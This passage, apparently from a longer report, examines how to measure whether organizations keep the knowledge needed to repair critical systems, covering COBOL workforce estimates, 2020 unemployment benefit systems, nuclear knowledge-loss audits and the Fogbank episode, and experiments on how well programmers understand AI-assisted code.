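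Other estimates of age are lower. Red Hat's *Legacies*, a podcast episode, gives an average of 53, based on conversations with experts who could not agree on a number. Computerworld's *Brain drain* has a better basis, an earlier survey of 357 IT professionals. Half put the average age of their COBOL staff at 45 or older, and 22% at 55 or older, though they were estimating their colleagues' ages.

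Official statistics can't settle the question because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't count COBOL programmers separately. Hypercubic instead applies the 10% retirement rate to an assumed 100,000 COBOL specialists in the US, which gives 10,000 departures a year. It compares this with the roughly 5,500 openings a year that the Bureau projects for computer programmers in all languages, and concludes that replacements are falling short. But those openings come almost entirely from people leaving the occupation, and 10,000 departures among COBOL specialists alone can't fit within a total of 5,500 for all languages, so at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

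Over long periods, estimates of the workforce depend heavily on the assumed retirement rate. Cobsolete, a blog hostile to COBOL, starts from an estimate of 2 million COBOL programmers in 2000 and assumes that 5% retire each year, which leaves about 717,000 in 2020 before counting recruits. At 10% a year, about 243,000 would be left.

Estimates of the amount of COBOL in use are no more reliable. Cobsolete traces the older ones to 1995, when the research firm Gartner projected that fixing the year-2000 problem would cost $300 billion, or a dollar per line. People inferred that the world had 300 billion lines of code, then multiplied that by COBOL's supposed share, 50% to 60%, to get 150 to 180 billion lines of COBOL. Cobsolete traces that share to a 1997 survey of 421 mainframe users, which couldn't measure code on other computers. This is one blogger's reconstruction, but it would explain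 why the figures sound precise even though nobody can produce the count behind them.

The figure of 220 billion lines of COBOL has been especially persistent. The blog post *5,000,000,000 per Year* (2004) repeats it from the head of a software conversion company, who got it from Gartner. The same executive said that programmers were adding 5 billion lines a year. At that rate, the total should have reached about 300 billion by 2020 unless companies were also retiring old code, but Fujitsu was still using 220 billion that year as the amount of COBOL ever written. The Stack credits the number to Reuters in 2017.

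The two surveys from 2021 produced new totals. The Open Mainframe Project extrapolated from volunteer respondents to 250 billion lines of COBOL. Among financial companies, over 15% had fewer than a million lines and about 7% had more than a billion. A few large companies can therefore determine the total, so whether they saw the invitation matters more than how many small ones replied.

The Micro Focus survey estimated that 775 to 850 billion lines of COBOL were in use. Respondents estimated how much COBOL their organizations ran, and 86% were very or fairly confident in their answers. The researchers weighted these answers using Micro Focus's estimates of the market for each type of computer, so the result depends partly on figures from the company that paid for the survey. The narrow range makes the estimate look more accurate than it is, because it can't account for organizations that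 never answered.

In 2023, the IT company OpenText told Fortune that the total amount of COBOL was between 220 and 800 billion lines. *COBOL MAINFRAME 2024* (2024), a presentation by the Dutch research institute CWI at a meeting in the Netherlands that year, estimated that the attendees were responsible for roughly 1.5 billion lines. This was also a rough estimate, but it was easier to check because each attendee could have counted the lines at their own workplace.

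### What a headcount says about one system

Even an accurate headcount would only show how many people know COBOL. Repairing a particular system also takes knowledge of that system, and programmers disagree about how much of a program someone can understand from knowing the language alone. One veteran told DW that you can read 40-year-old COBOL and work out pretty much what the programmer was doing and why. Another programmer with years of COBOL experience reports in Cobsolete being completely lost in every unfamiliar COBOL program.

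Fujitsu describes a customer whose 2,500 sites all ran on 20 million lines of COBOL that only two people in the company understood. One of them was about to retire, which would leave a bus factor of 1. Fujitsu sells conversions from COBOL and doesn't name the customer, so the story is weak evidence of how common such cases are. It does show that a national count of COBOL programmers is a poor measure of whether a particular system can be repaired. Even in a country with a million of them, anyone this company hired would face 20 million unfamiliar lines. Conversely, the invented benefits agency could still repair its software during a national shortage if its own six engineers knew all ten modules.

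Government auditors get closer because they look at one system at a time. Walsh (2023), in *Agencies Need to Continue Addressing Critical Legacy Systems*, summarized for Congress what the Government Accountability Office had found about old federal systems:

- The Social Security Administration had to rehire retired employees to maintain its COBOL systems (reported in 2016).
- The Internal Revenue Service was short of staff with the skills to support key tax-processing systems in old languages (2018).
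- The Office of Personnel Management put back two milestones in replacing an old financial system by a year, partly because its staff lacked expertise in that system (2022).

The last case is the most relevant because it concerns knowledge of one system rather than of a language. The first shows that the people with the knowledge were no longer employed there but could still be reached, though that could change at any time. The three cases can't show how common the problem is, because auditors tend to look where they expect trouble. A staff shortage is also different from a failed repair, and the testimony describes no test of whether the remaining staff could diagnose a fault.

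A few governments ask about systems more broadly. Japan has surveyed companies about legacy systems whose inner workings nobody understands, and the UK government scores the risk of its legacy IT. This is better than counting programmers, but whoever fills in the form can still be wrong about what colleagues know. A more useful survey would ask, for each critical system, who could find the cause of a new fault, how quickly, and with what help. It would also ask for names, as nuclear sites do when they audit critical knowledge.

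### Unemployment benefits in 2020

The pandemic put many old government systems under strain at once. In March 2020, US unemployment claims rose far above any previous level. Congress then extended benefits to self-employed and gig workers and added $600 a week to every payment. State agencies had to change their software while processing the surge in claims. In 28 states that software was written in COBOL, and the other 22 had moved to newer systems.

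Navarrete (2026), in *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, compared the two groups before and after the emergency declaration of March 13. The main data were daily credit and debit card spending in each state up to the end of 2020, relative to January. In simplified form, the model was:

spending = state effect + day effect + β × (COBOL state after March 13) + controls

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the day effect accounts for anything that affected the whole country on the same day. With both removed, β is the extra change in spending in COBOL states. Navarrete ran a similar monthly comparison for the share of benefit claims that took more than 70 days to pay.

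| Controls added in turn | Card spending in COBOL states (percentage points) | Claims over 70 days late (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| State and date only | −4.1 | +2.3 |
| Republican vote share in 2016 | −2.8 | +2.1 |
| Five more features of each state, such as poverty | −2.6 | +3.8 |
| Unemployment rate | −2.4 | +4.0 |

Vote share matters because COBOL states leaned more Democratic and their residents stayed at home more, which would have cut spending anyway. Navarrete therefore prefers the second row. The richest quarter of households, who were least likely to need unemployment benefits, showed no significant difference in spending, which is consistent with late benefits having caused the gap.

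States did not end up with COBOL at random, so some other difference between them could explain part of the result. Navarrete also relied on news articles to classify 26 of the states, and reporters may have been more likely to mention COBOL where a system was in trouble. This probably had little effect, since the state agencies' association classifies only two states differently.

The study is good evidence that states with old systems served people worse in the crisis, but much weaker evidence that anyone had lost the understanding needed to repair those systems. Navarrete uses COBOL as a proxy for an outdated benefits system and accepts that the language may not account for the whole difference. States that kept COBOL may also have had clumsier websites, older machines and more manual work. In Wisconsin, the software rejected more than 250,000 claims in 2020, compared with 50,000 to 100,000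 in earlier years, and the unit that dealt with them grew from 16 people to 140. Wisconsin would have needed those staff even if its programmers had understood every line of the code. States with newer systems also had long delays. In both groups, more than 15% of the claims paid in each of the last six months of 2020 were over 70 days late.

Some details do suggest a shortage of knowledge. Several COBOL states needed programmers at the same time and could not find enough, even after some came out of retirement. Before the pandemic, COBOL states had paid a smaller share of claims late than other states, so any weakness stayed hidden until the rules changed and claims surged. Cognitive debt could produce this pattern, but so could a rigid, overloaded system whose original programmers all still worked on it.

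Navarrete reports, citing a senior adviser to the House Speaker, that policymakers would have preferred to raise benefits as a share of each person's former pay but expected that changing the state systems to do this would take too long. They chose the flat $600 even though it gave most recipients more than they had earned at work. This shows that the systems were hard to change, but not whether the cause was the code, the machines or a lack of people who understood them.

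To separate these explanations, a study would have to compare COBOL states that kept their experienced programmers with those that lost them. Navarrete has no data on this. The economic cost is also uncertain. An earlier version of the paper, *COBOLing together UI benefits*, estimated it to be at least $105 billion. The 2026 draft lowers that to $40 billion, using a deliberately cautious calculation that covers only April to July.

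### Counting the same expert ten times

The rush for programmers in 2020 shows another weakness of workforce surveys. Each state could have a plausible plan for getting help, but the plans could all fail at once if they relied on the same people.

Suppose that the invented benefits agency and nine others each tell a national survey that three people can repair their payment system. Each agency is counting one engineer of its own and the same two contractors, so the 30 experts reported by the survey are only 12 different people.

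On most nights this makes no difference, because faults at different agencies rarely coincide. Then a new law forces all ten to change their software in the same week, and all ten payment runs fail. Each repair takes two people, as in the claim the invented agency set out to test. The two contractors can each join the engineer at one agency, so two agencies have a pair and the other eight have one person each, although every agency answered the survey truthfully.

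Navarrete does not report how many states were counting on the same programmers, so we can't tell from this study how much double counting there was. Surveyors could measure it by collecting names, or codes that identify people without revealing who they are, and removing the repeats. They should also ask how much of each contractor's time the agency has reserved for an emergency, because a contractor who has promised ten agencies to come within an hour can keep that promise to only one if they all need help at once.

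The same care applies to the respondents. If thirty employees of one bank answer a survey about skills, they all describe the same employer's situation.

### When AI can read COBOL

AI tools that explain COBOL have made counts of COBOL programmers harder to interpret. *Lost in Translation* (Thomas, 2026) gives examples from customers of IBM's tool. Royal Bank of Canada used it to map how its applications depend on each other and how data flows between them. A social insurance organization used it to cut the time needed to find superfluous code from about eight hours to nearer 30 minutes. Thomas is an IBM executive, and finding superfluous code is a different task from diagnosing a fault, but 65% of respondents to BMC's 2025 survey were already using generative AI with the mainframe.

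A Java programmer with such a tool can now do work that used to require a COBOL specialist, so a shortage of specialists matters less than it did. Surveys that count only specialists will exaggerate the problem. Surveys that ask managers whether their teams can maintain a system may understate it, because a manager can truthfully answer yes even if the team depends on the tool. The same question meant something different in 2018, so a rise in scores since then could reflect better tools, better understanding or both. Surveys should therefore ask separately about repair with and without the tool.

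Repairing a system also takes more than reading its code. Thomas argues that a mainframe system is hard to replace less because of its COBOL than because of everything around it, including the databases, the security software and the programs that manage transactions. IBM has an interest in saying this, since it sells the mainframes. The argument still applies to repair, because a fault can be in the surrounding software too. Some tools do more than read code. Hypercubic sells one that lets AI agents work directly with a mainframe's files, jobs and error codes.

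An AI model also complicates the count of shared experts. If ten agencies list the same model, it can work for all ten at once, unlike a contractor. But if the service fails, or the model misreads code the agencies share, all ten are affected. A survey that removes duplicate contractors should also record which AI services each agency relies on.

*State of the Mainframe in 2026* (McKenny, 2026), which summarizes BMC's latest survey, reports that respondents preferred AI that recommends actions to AI that carries them out. Keeping a person in charge of the final step is a safeguard only if that person can tell a good recommendation from a bad one, and the preference is not evidence that they can. The question about unaided repair has a similar weakness, because someone who has used an AI tool for every fault in the past two years has little basis for saying what they could do without it.

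## Auditing critical knowledge before people leave: nuclear sites and decommissioning

Since about 2000, some nuclear operators have run knowledge audits, which are structured reviews of what an organization must know, who knows it and how soon it could lose that knowledge. An audit considers one employee at a time, whereas a workforce survey counts people who share a skill. For each employee, the audit estimates when that person will leave and how hard it would be to replace them. Managers can then see whose knowledge to pass on first.

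### Why decommissioning is a hard case

Decommissioning a nuclear site means removing the radioactive material and then cleaning and demolishing the buildings, which can take longer than anyone's career. The UK's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA) is responsible for 17 old nuclear sites. It expects to demolish the last buildings at the largest, Sellafield, by 2125, according to the National Audit Office's *Decommissioning Sellafield* (2024). In 2020, the NDA planned to finish clearing its ten Magnox power stations, which used an early type of British reactor, in 2105.

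In the meantime, staff have to keep old plants safe and working. Sellafield tests its waste in a laboratory that is over 70 years old and in extremely poor condition. One of its silos leaks about 2,100 liters of contaminated water a day, and Sellafield cannot fix the leak. Many of the buildings weren't designed with decommissioning in mind, so even a complete set of original drawings might not show how to take them apart.

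The records are far from complete. David Peattie, the NDA's chief executive, told members of parliament at a Public Accounts Committee hearing, *The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's management of the Magnox contract* (2020), that the Magnox sites had kept poor records because the material was so hazardous. Next to each reactor is a vault about the size of a double-decker bus, which workers filled over 30 or 40 years, and Peattie said "we get a surprise" when people examine one.

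The committee had earlier found that the NDA's failed contract for cleaning up the Magnox sites cost taxpayers about £122 million. The UK government's response, also titled *The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's management of the Magnox contract*, reprints the passage in which the committee named inadequate knowledge of the sites as a key cause, along with a lack of commercial skills. World Nuclear News' *NDA has 'lack of knowledge' of nuclear legacy sites, say MPs* reports that the committee later called the NDA's lack of knowledge about its waste "perpetual".

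Knowledge missing from the records isn't always lost. In March 2024, Sellafield's central database listed the condition of 18% of its most important buildings and equipment as "unknown". Sellafield told the National Audit Office that the true figure was 9%, and that a short-staffed central team had not entered the rest of the information. But if workers kept no list of what they put in a vault, and all of them have since died, an audit can't recover that knowledge.

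### Scoring each person

The best-known nuclear audit comes from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US public power company with three nuclear plants. Between 1980 and 2006, TVA shrank from 53,000 employees to fewer than 12,600. It hired very few beginners and encouraged people to retire, which left it with a workforce whose average age was 48. The average retirement age was 56. Boyles (2008), in *Risk Management of Knowledge Loss in Nuclear Industry Organizations*, explains how TVA's nuclear division began scoring its employees in 2000. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) published the method in 2006 and updated it in 2017 in *Knowledge Loss Risk Management in Nuclear Organizations*.

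Each employee gets two scores from 1 to 5. The attrition factor shows how soon the person is likely to leave, based on a date they have given or on their age and length of service. The position factor, which their manager assigns, shows how hard it would be to replace what they know. The 2017 levels are, in slightly shortened form:

| Score | Attrition factor: expected departure | Position factor: knowledge and skills |
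|---|---|---|
| 5 | This calendar year or next fiscal year | Critical and unique; undocumented; takes 3–5 years of training and experience; no ready replacements |
| 4 | Third calendar year from now | Critical; some documentation, or limited duplication at other sites; takes 2–4 years of focused training |
| 3 | Fourth year | Important and systematized; documented, or other people on site have it; recruits can learn it in 1–2 years |
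| 2 | Fifth year | Procedural or not mission-critical; up-to-date procedures; training takes less than a year |
| 1 | Sixth year or later | Common; recruits who have it are readily available |

Managers multiply the two scores, and the total determines what they do next.

| Total | Label | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 20–25 | High priority | Act immediately: write a replacement plan with due dates, including training and a plan for retaining the person's knowledge |
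| 16–19 | Priority | Plan when and how to replace the person |
| 10–15 | High importance | Look ahead to how the organization will fill the position and cover the work |
| 1–9 | Important | Recognize what the position does and decide whether it needs a replacement |

The position factor is a matter of judgment, and the IAEA warns that managers tend to rate their best performers as having unique knowledge, so it recommends that the management team review the ratings together. An excellent engineer whose colleagues know the same equipment might deserve a 3, while a mediocre one who alone understands a critical, undocumented system should get a 5.

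### What multiplying the scores hides

Suppose the invented benefits agency scores its six on-call engineers. One knows the ledger module and will retire this year. The module has some documentation, but a successor would need about three years to learn it. Another engineer is the only person who can repair the eligibility rules, and does not plan to leave.

| Engineer | Attrition factor | Position factor | Total | Result |
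|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retiring, knows the ledger module | 5 | 4 | 20 | Immediate action |
| Staying, only person able to repair the eligibility rules | 1 | 5 | 5 | Lowest band |

A receptionist who is retiring this year, and whose job any recruit could do, would also score 5 (5 × 1).

The second engineer's low score is misleading for an agency that cares about repair. The agency wanted any two of its six engineers to be able to repair a new fault within eight hours, but the 10 of 15 possible pairs that don't include this engineer couldn't repair the eligibility rules. The agency already has this problem, and it becomes urgent whenever the engineer is on vacation. The attrition factor can't show this because it measures only when people will leave for good.

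TVA's own results show the same pattern. In 2007, according to Boyles, it had 48 positions that required unique knowledge. Only nine of them scored 20 or more, while 30 scored 5 because the people in them were not expected to leave for years. The multiplication gave 193 positions of all kinds a score of 15 or more, but most of these were held by people who were easy to replace. In 141 of them, the person was about to leave but had knowledge rated 3, meaning that documents or colleagues already covered it.

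The simplest correction is to stop letting a low attrition factor cancel out a high position factor. The IAEA recommends a retention plan for anyone with a position factor of 5, whatever their total. At TVA, this rule would have added 39 positions to the 12 with totals of 20 or more, so only 51 of about 11,800 positions would have needed plans.

A further correction is to compare the time left with the time it takes to train a successor:

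slack = years until the person leaves − years needed to train a successor

If an engineer with unique knowledge will leave in four and a half years and a successor needs five, the slack is −0.5 years, so training should have started six months ago. Yet the total is only 10 (2 × 5), a score at which managers are advised to "look ahead". The attrition scale is also too short for some jobs. At Hanford, a US nuclear cleanup site, qualifying to oversee certain projects can take up to 10 years, according to a government audit quoted by Weapons Complex Monitor. A successor might need to start training while the current director still has an attrition factor of 1.

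Both methods depend on knowing when people will leave. In 2024, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) warned that 44% of staff at the federal office that oversees nuclear cleanup would be eligible to retire by 2030. But by late 2025, the office's vacancy rate had already reached 45%, up from 17% in the 2024 audit, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026). Almost half of the vacancies were in mission-critical jobs.

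People can also fall ill or take another job with little notice. When auditing the knowledge needed to repair a critical system, it is safer to assume that anyone could be unavailable tomorrow and to check whether someone else could do the repair. Expected departure dates still help decide whose successor to train first.

### Counting by competence

Scoring people separately can also miss the risk of two people with the same knowledge leaving together. If two engineers share the same knowledge, each one's manager can correctly assign a position factor of 3 because someone else on site has it. If both will retire this year, each scores 15, and neither score triggers immediate action even though the site is about to lose the knowledge.

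The 2017 revision recommends a review of the whole organization alongside the individual scores. Managers list the processes that support the organization's goals and the competences each process needs. They then make a matrix showing which employees have which competences, and compare the number of people available with the number needed, both now and after expected departures.

The IAEA illustrates this with a five-person unit that runs a training simulator. Three of the five employees are due to leave or move.

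| Competence | People needed | Available now | Available later, as printed | Available if all three go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Turbine | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Electrical | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Licensing | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Instrumentation and control | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is a recount from the employees marked in the example, and it differs from the printed forecast for the reactor. Both people who know the reactor are due to leave, so nobody who knows it would be left. This mistake is easy to make even with five people and five competences, and a spreadsheet that recalculates the totals would prevent it. In the recount, one employee would also be the only person left for both electrical work and licensing, so the unit would have trouble if it needed both at once.

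A matrix is useful only if its competences are specific. A column headed "COBOL" would be as uninformative as a headcount of COBOL programmers. The invented agency needs a separate column for finding faults in each of the ten modules, and more columns for the module boundaries where faults are most likely.

The revision also includes a self-assessment, which takes less time than a full review. Employees list their main tasks and rate each piece of knowledge by how rare it is:

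1. It is documented, and more than one person in the department has it.
2. It is undocumented, but people in the department and elsewhere in the organization have it.
3. It is undocumented, and within the organization only the department has it, though others in the industry do too.
4. It is undocumented and nobody else in the organization has it, but others in the industry do.
5. It is undocumented and nobody else in the industry has it.

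Rating each piece of knowledge is better than giving each person a single score, since an engineer may have routine knowledge of nine modules and unique knowledge of one. But employees have to guess what their colleagues know, and they may have reasons to distort their answers. The IAEA notes that some experts keep knowledge to themselves because they fear losing their status or job, while others believe they know nothing worth sharing. It also suggests making the self-assessment part of performance appraisals, which would give people a reason to exaggerate how rare their knowledge is. Employees could also have an AI model write their answers.

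### Interviewing people before they leave

Once an audit has identified someone whose knowledge is at risk, an interviewer tries to capture that person's tacit knowledge, which they use but have not written down, and often cannot fully write down. TVA's questionnaire, which the IAEA adopted, asks what employees would tell their replacement if they had only one day left, and what they had to learn the hard way. Other questions cover equipment, special tools, useful contacts and where to find drawings or spare parts.

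The interviewer's most useful questions for repair are about patterns: complicated faults that involve several components, shortcuts for diagnosing particular equipment, early signs of a major failure, and sounds or readings that seem alarming but are normal. This focus matches what TVA learned from its audits. Boyles reports that less knowledge was at risk than the company had suspected, and that the risk was greatest in specialized technical jobs and problem-solving strategies.

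The questionnaire initially produces only a list. It tells employees to describe what they know in general terms, without explaining how to do anything, because someone will return later for the details. Managers then decide what to do about each item. They can write a procedure, train a successor, arrange to bring back a retired employee, or replace the equipment so that nobody needs the knowledge.

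Sellafield uses a process called Retention of Critical Knowledge to capture what people know before they leave. In 2011, the NDA's radioactive waste directorate, which was planning an underground disposal site, tried a version of it. *Application of Knowledge Management to the UK's Radioactive Waste Management Programme* (Clark and Wisbey, 2014) explains that the directorate preferred to have a successor work alongside the expert. When it lacked the time or money for that, it interviewed the expert and kept a transcript, which it hoped to turn into pages on an internal wiki. It later used the method more routinely, especially when only one person was qualified for a role.

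By 2014, the directorate had captured more than 100 years of combined experience. That figure adds up the careers of the people it interviewed, so it doesn't measure how much they passed on. The directorate judged the trial "highly successful", but Clark and Wisbey give no criteria for success and report no test of whether a successor could use the transcripts.

The NDA also commissioned a tool from the risk-management company DNV. DNV's *Identify and retain critical knowledge* describes the tool, a web application that assesses the risk of losing knowledge across the NDA's staff. DNV, which had earlier tried out an approach to knowledge retention at the NDA's largest site, also coached the NDA's knowledge management team in capturing knowledge. This led to a toolkit that includes audiovisual recordings, knowledge maps and short digital "bytes" of knowledge. DNV, which is describing its own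 product, says that it validated the tool in pilots and that the NDA can now identify its critical knowledge. It doesn't say how it validated the tool, gives no figures and mentions no test with successors.

These interviews may well have helped. But nothing in these accounts suggests that a departing engineer's successor had to pass a test, as reactor operators must to get their licenses. A basic test would be easy to arrange while the expert is still employed. The successor would attempt a realistic task using the transcript, while the expert watched without helping and noted each point where the successor got stuck. The expert could then fill in what the transcript had left out. An organization that waits for the next real fault to test its transcripts will find the gaps after the expert who could have filled them has gone.

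Clark and Wisbey describe a steam train society near the directorate's office that had fully restored an engine but lacked the experience to set its valves and gauges safely. The society was lucky to find a retired engineer who had done the job for years.

### Losing and recovering Fogbank

The US government had a similar problem with Fogbank, a material it needed to refurbish the W76 submarine-launched nuclear warhead. Fogbank's composition and function are classified. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) describes how the knowledge of making it was lost. The facilities that made it closed in the 1990s, and all but a small pilot plant were later dismantled. By 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the weapons, had few records of how workers had made Fogbank in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left.

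NNSA recognized the danger. In 2000, it listed making Fogbank among the highest risks to the program and drew up a plan with three parts, none of which it fully carried out:

- **Build a new plant early.** NNSA wanted two years to relearn the process before full production, but the plant opened about a year late, after an unrealistic schedule and a dispute over safety rules.
- **Practice in the pilot plant.** NNSA did this from 2000 to 2003, then ran out of money for it because other weapons had priority. When work resumed, staff discovered that certain techniques greatly affected the quality of the product.
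- **Develop a substitute.** NNSA dropped this idea early on, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having done so before. It returned to the idea only in 2007.

In March 2007, NNSA found problems with the final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished in September 2008, a year late. The problems cost $69 million, including $23 million to develop the substitute and $24 million to keep an assembly plant on standby.

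NNSA disputes part of this account. In a reply reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it denied having lost the recipe for Fogbank or forgotten how to make it. It said starting production of a complex material from scratch is always difficult, and the retirement of experienced staff had made it harder. It said the new Fogbank was at least as good as the original.

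If GAO is right that NNSA had kept few records, better ones might have prevented the trouble with Fogbank. If NNSA did have the recipe, it was not enough to make usable material on schedule. Neither account separates the effect of losing the staff from that of losing the plant, so Fogbank doesn't prove that written instructions would have failed. The pilot plant provides more direct evidence, because staff there learned which techniques mattered by making the material.

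Fogbank also shows that an organization can recover lost knowledge if it has enough time. NNSA began making the material successfully in spring 2008, roughly two years after the new plant opened. Its original estimate of two years was about right, but the plant opened late and left only one year for the work.

### Whether audits predict trouble

Very little evidence shows that a bad audit result predicts later trouble, or that a good one means an organization is safe. The IAEA says the scoring method has proved useful at many nuclear plants, though it admits implementation is often weak. But neither the IAEA nor Boyles reports whether the positions with high scores later caused more failures, delays or botched repairs than the others. Boyles also gives no scores from the start of TVA's program to compare with those from 2007.

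The measures of success that the IAEA suggests include the number of interviews, the number of visits to a knowledge database and the quality of experts' written reports. These wouldn't show whether anyone still understands a system well enough to repair it. The IAEA's example of a successful program is one that fulfills more than 80% of its retention plans, which an organization could do even if no successor had learned to repair anything.

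The two assessments made before the Fogbank failure gave conflicting results. NNSA's own risk list included the material seven years before the failure. But GAO's workforce audit, *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005), found that efforts to recruit and keep people with critical skills were "generally effective" at eight weapons sites, including Y-12, where the Fogbank trouble emerged two years later. The sites had hired 69% more of these people than they had lost, and almost all of the 20 managers interviewed believed they had the staff they needed.

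The 2005 audit may have been right, since it assessed whether the sites had the people for their current mission. A site can be fully staffed for its current work without anyone who knows how to make a material it stopped making in the 1990s. The risk list worked better because it named a specific task. Two assessments are too few to establish a rule, but the contrast supports asking about particular repairs instead of general skills.

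Other official reports link staff shortages to problems, but mostly after the problems have occurred. GAO says that workforce problems at the US cleanup office had already caused delays, cost overruns and accidents by 2024. At Sellafield, managers agreed in 2021 to cut 2,500 jobs by 2031 without a workforce plan showing that they could do so safely. According to the National Audit Office, the site's safety team expressed serious concern in 2022 about the workforce's declining capability. The office also found that staff shortages were increasingly forcing buildings to close. These reports show that losing staff does harm, but not that a knowledge audit would have identified the most harmful losses in advance.

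To test whether audit scores predict how well a site handles later faults, researchers would need to collect scores from many sites and follow those sites for several years. They would also have to account for managers acting on high scores. If a plant scores an engineer at 25, trains a successor and then has no trouble, the audit may look like a false alarm even though it worked. Testing successors would avoid much of this problem, because it would show within weeks whether they can do what the departing expert could.

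## Testing people's understanding with questions and planted faults

A knowledge audit uses people's jobs, departure dates and managers' opinions to estimate what they know. A test checks whether they can do a task that is hard without that knowledge. Tests take work to prepare and take up engineers' time, but they can reveal knowledge, or a lack of it, that work records miss.

Since 2025, researchers have used such tests to measure how well programmers understand code that AI helped them write. The experiments are small and mostly involve short programs, so their numbers don't apply directly to a payment system. But they provide tested examples of questions and scoring, and some evidence about which signs of understanding are unreliable.

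### Four kinds of task

An assessor at the invented benefits agency could set these tasks on a copy of its payment software.

| Task | Invented example | What success shows | How to score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict behavior on a new input | A household reports a birth the day after its award was calculated. How much will the next payment be? | The engineer can trace the program's logic | Run the copy and compare |
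| Locate where a change belongs | A new law caps deductions at 15% of an award. Which files have to change? | The engineer knows how the parts fit together | Compare with a list prepared in advance, and deduct points for wrong files |
| Explain a design choice | Why does the scheduler wait for the bank's acknowledgment before marking a payment as sent? | The engineer can tell a deliberate provision from a mistake | Two people score the answer separately against written criteria |
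| Find and fix a seeded fault | The copy pays some households twice. Find the cause and correct it. | The engineer can do most of a repair | Record whether and when they find the cause, how many false alarms they raise, and whether the fix passes hidden tests |

A seeded fault is an error deliberately placed in a copy or simulation of a system. Asking an engineer to find and fix one is the closest test to a real repair, but it also takes the longest to prepare. Finding and fixing should be scored separately, because an engineer may correctly identify the cause and then write a fix that breaks another part of the system. False alarms should also be counted, because someone who marks every suspicious line will eventually mark the faulty one.

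Explanations are the hardest to score. If everyone who made a decision has left and nobody recorded the reason, the assessor has no correct answer to compare with. Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, asked graduate students how three functions in a sports website worked together. Two of the researchers scored the answers independently, and their scores agreed closely. They gave 3 points for a complete answer, 2 for one that missed a minor detail, 1 for some relevant knowledge with a serious gap or error, and 0 for a wrong or blank answer. The researchers also asked which files a new error message would affect, what would happen if someone removed a block of code, and which function to check first when a form failed to reset.

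An assessor also has to decide what an explanation should be about. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), which analyzes how programmers work with AI agents, scores their understanding of the process separately from their understanding of the solution. An engineer may be able to describe exactly how they got an agent to write the deductions module without knowing how the module calculates a deduction.

People can score well on badly written questions without understanding the system. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues checked for this in *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) by giving 12 of their questions to two students who had not seen the code. The students got 38% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so the wording wasn't giving the answers away. In a pilot for *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin noticed people scrolling between questions to work out one answer from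 another, and split the quiz into separate pages. The agency could give its questions to outside engineers and drop any they answer as well as its own staff do.

### Finding faults in code that AI helped write

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) tested whether people find faults more easily in code they wrote alone than in code they produced with AI. The 35 participants were students, academic staff and professional developers who knew Java. Each participant worked under every condition (a crossover design), so the researchers could compare the same person's results across conditions.

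The study used three small programming tasks: removing a line break from the end of a text, converting percentages into grades, and calculating an invoice. Each participant did one task alone, did another with an AI chat assistant, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied the order and which task went with which condition. They told participants that the study was about code quality and efficiency, so that nobody would study the code to prepare for a test.

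The participants' two programs had to pass a set of tests. An experimenter then planted four faults in each, and five in a ready-made solution to the third job. A fault might change a number by one, reverse a condition or turn a plus into a minus, but the program would still compile. Participants saw the job description and the code, and marked the faults without other resources.

| | Code written alone | Code written with AI | Unseen code |
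|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Wrong markings, all participants | 3 | 4 | 17 |
| Average time to finish | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Seconds per fault found, simple average | 37.1 | 60.4 | 108.5 |
| Seconds per fault found, modeled | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| 95% interval for the modeled time | 27.0–39.3 | 34.4–50.1 | 72.2–105.2 |

The modeled times adjust for the job, the order and the participants' skills. They are shorter than the simple averages because the model uses logarithms, which reduces the influence of a few very slow people.

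According to the model, people needed 22% less time per fault for code they had written alone than for code they had written with AI. The 95% interval runs from about 1% to 38%, so the loss from using AI could be trivial or substantial. People needed 52% less time per fault for code they had written with AI than for code they had not seen before, a larger and more certain difference. Writing prompts, checking the output and getting it to pass the tests evidently taught them something about the code.

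This bears on Wheeler's argument that work records no longer show who understands a system. The people who had produced a program with AI did know more about it than people who had never seen it. But they worked with a chat assistant, and many had to correct or combine its output, whereas an engineer who merges an agent's finished change may do much less.

With AI, participants spent about ten minutes less programming per job and 30 seconds more looking for faults. They also missed 20% of the faults in the AI-assisted code, compared with 11.5% in their own. In a payment system, one missed fault could easily outweigh the ten minutes saved. Participants who took more of their final code from the model and copied more of the job description into their prompts were slower to find faults.

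The test partly measured memory. Participants said they had found 59% of the faults in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. They looked for the faults in the same session they wrote the programs, whereas an engineer on call may not have seen a module for two years. The advantage of having written the code might be much smaller after that long.

Other limits make it hard to apply the result to critical systems. Each job required only one Java method, a named block of code. Participants knew that faults were present and didn't have to fix them. The researchers recruited whoever was convenient, and many participants were students. The AI was Qwen3-32B, a small model that ran on the researchers' own equipment with its reasoning mode switched off. Oertel and colleagues point out that a stronger model could widen the gap, because people would have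 less to correct, or narrow it, because the code would look more like what they expected.

### Where the experiments disagree

Shen and Tamkin tested whether people learn less about an unfamiliar tool when AI helps them use it. They randomly assigned 52 developers to work with or without an AI chat assistant on two tasks using Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. Developers who had used AI for the tasks scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. If AI made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance in about one in a hundred experiments. The gap is about 15 percentage points, although the paper reports it as 17% and Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship program supported the work, gives averages of 50% with AI and 67% without.

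The AI group wasn't significantly faster either. The largest gap was on debugging questions, perhaps because people without AI had run into more errors and had to resolve them.

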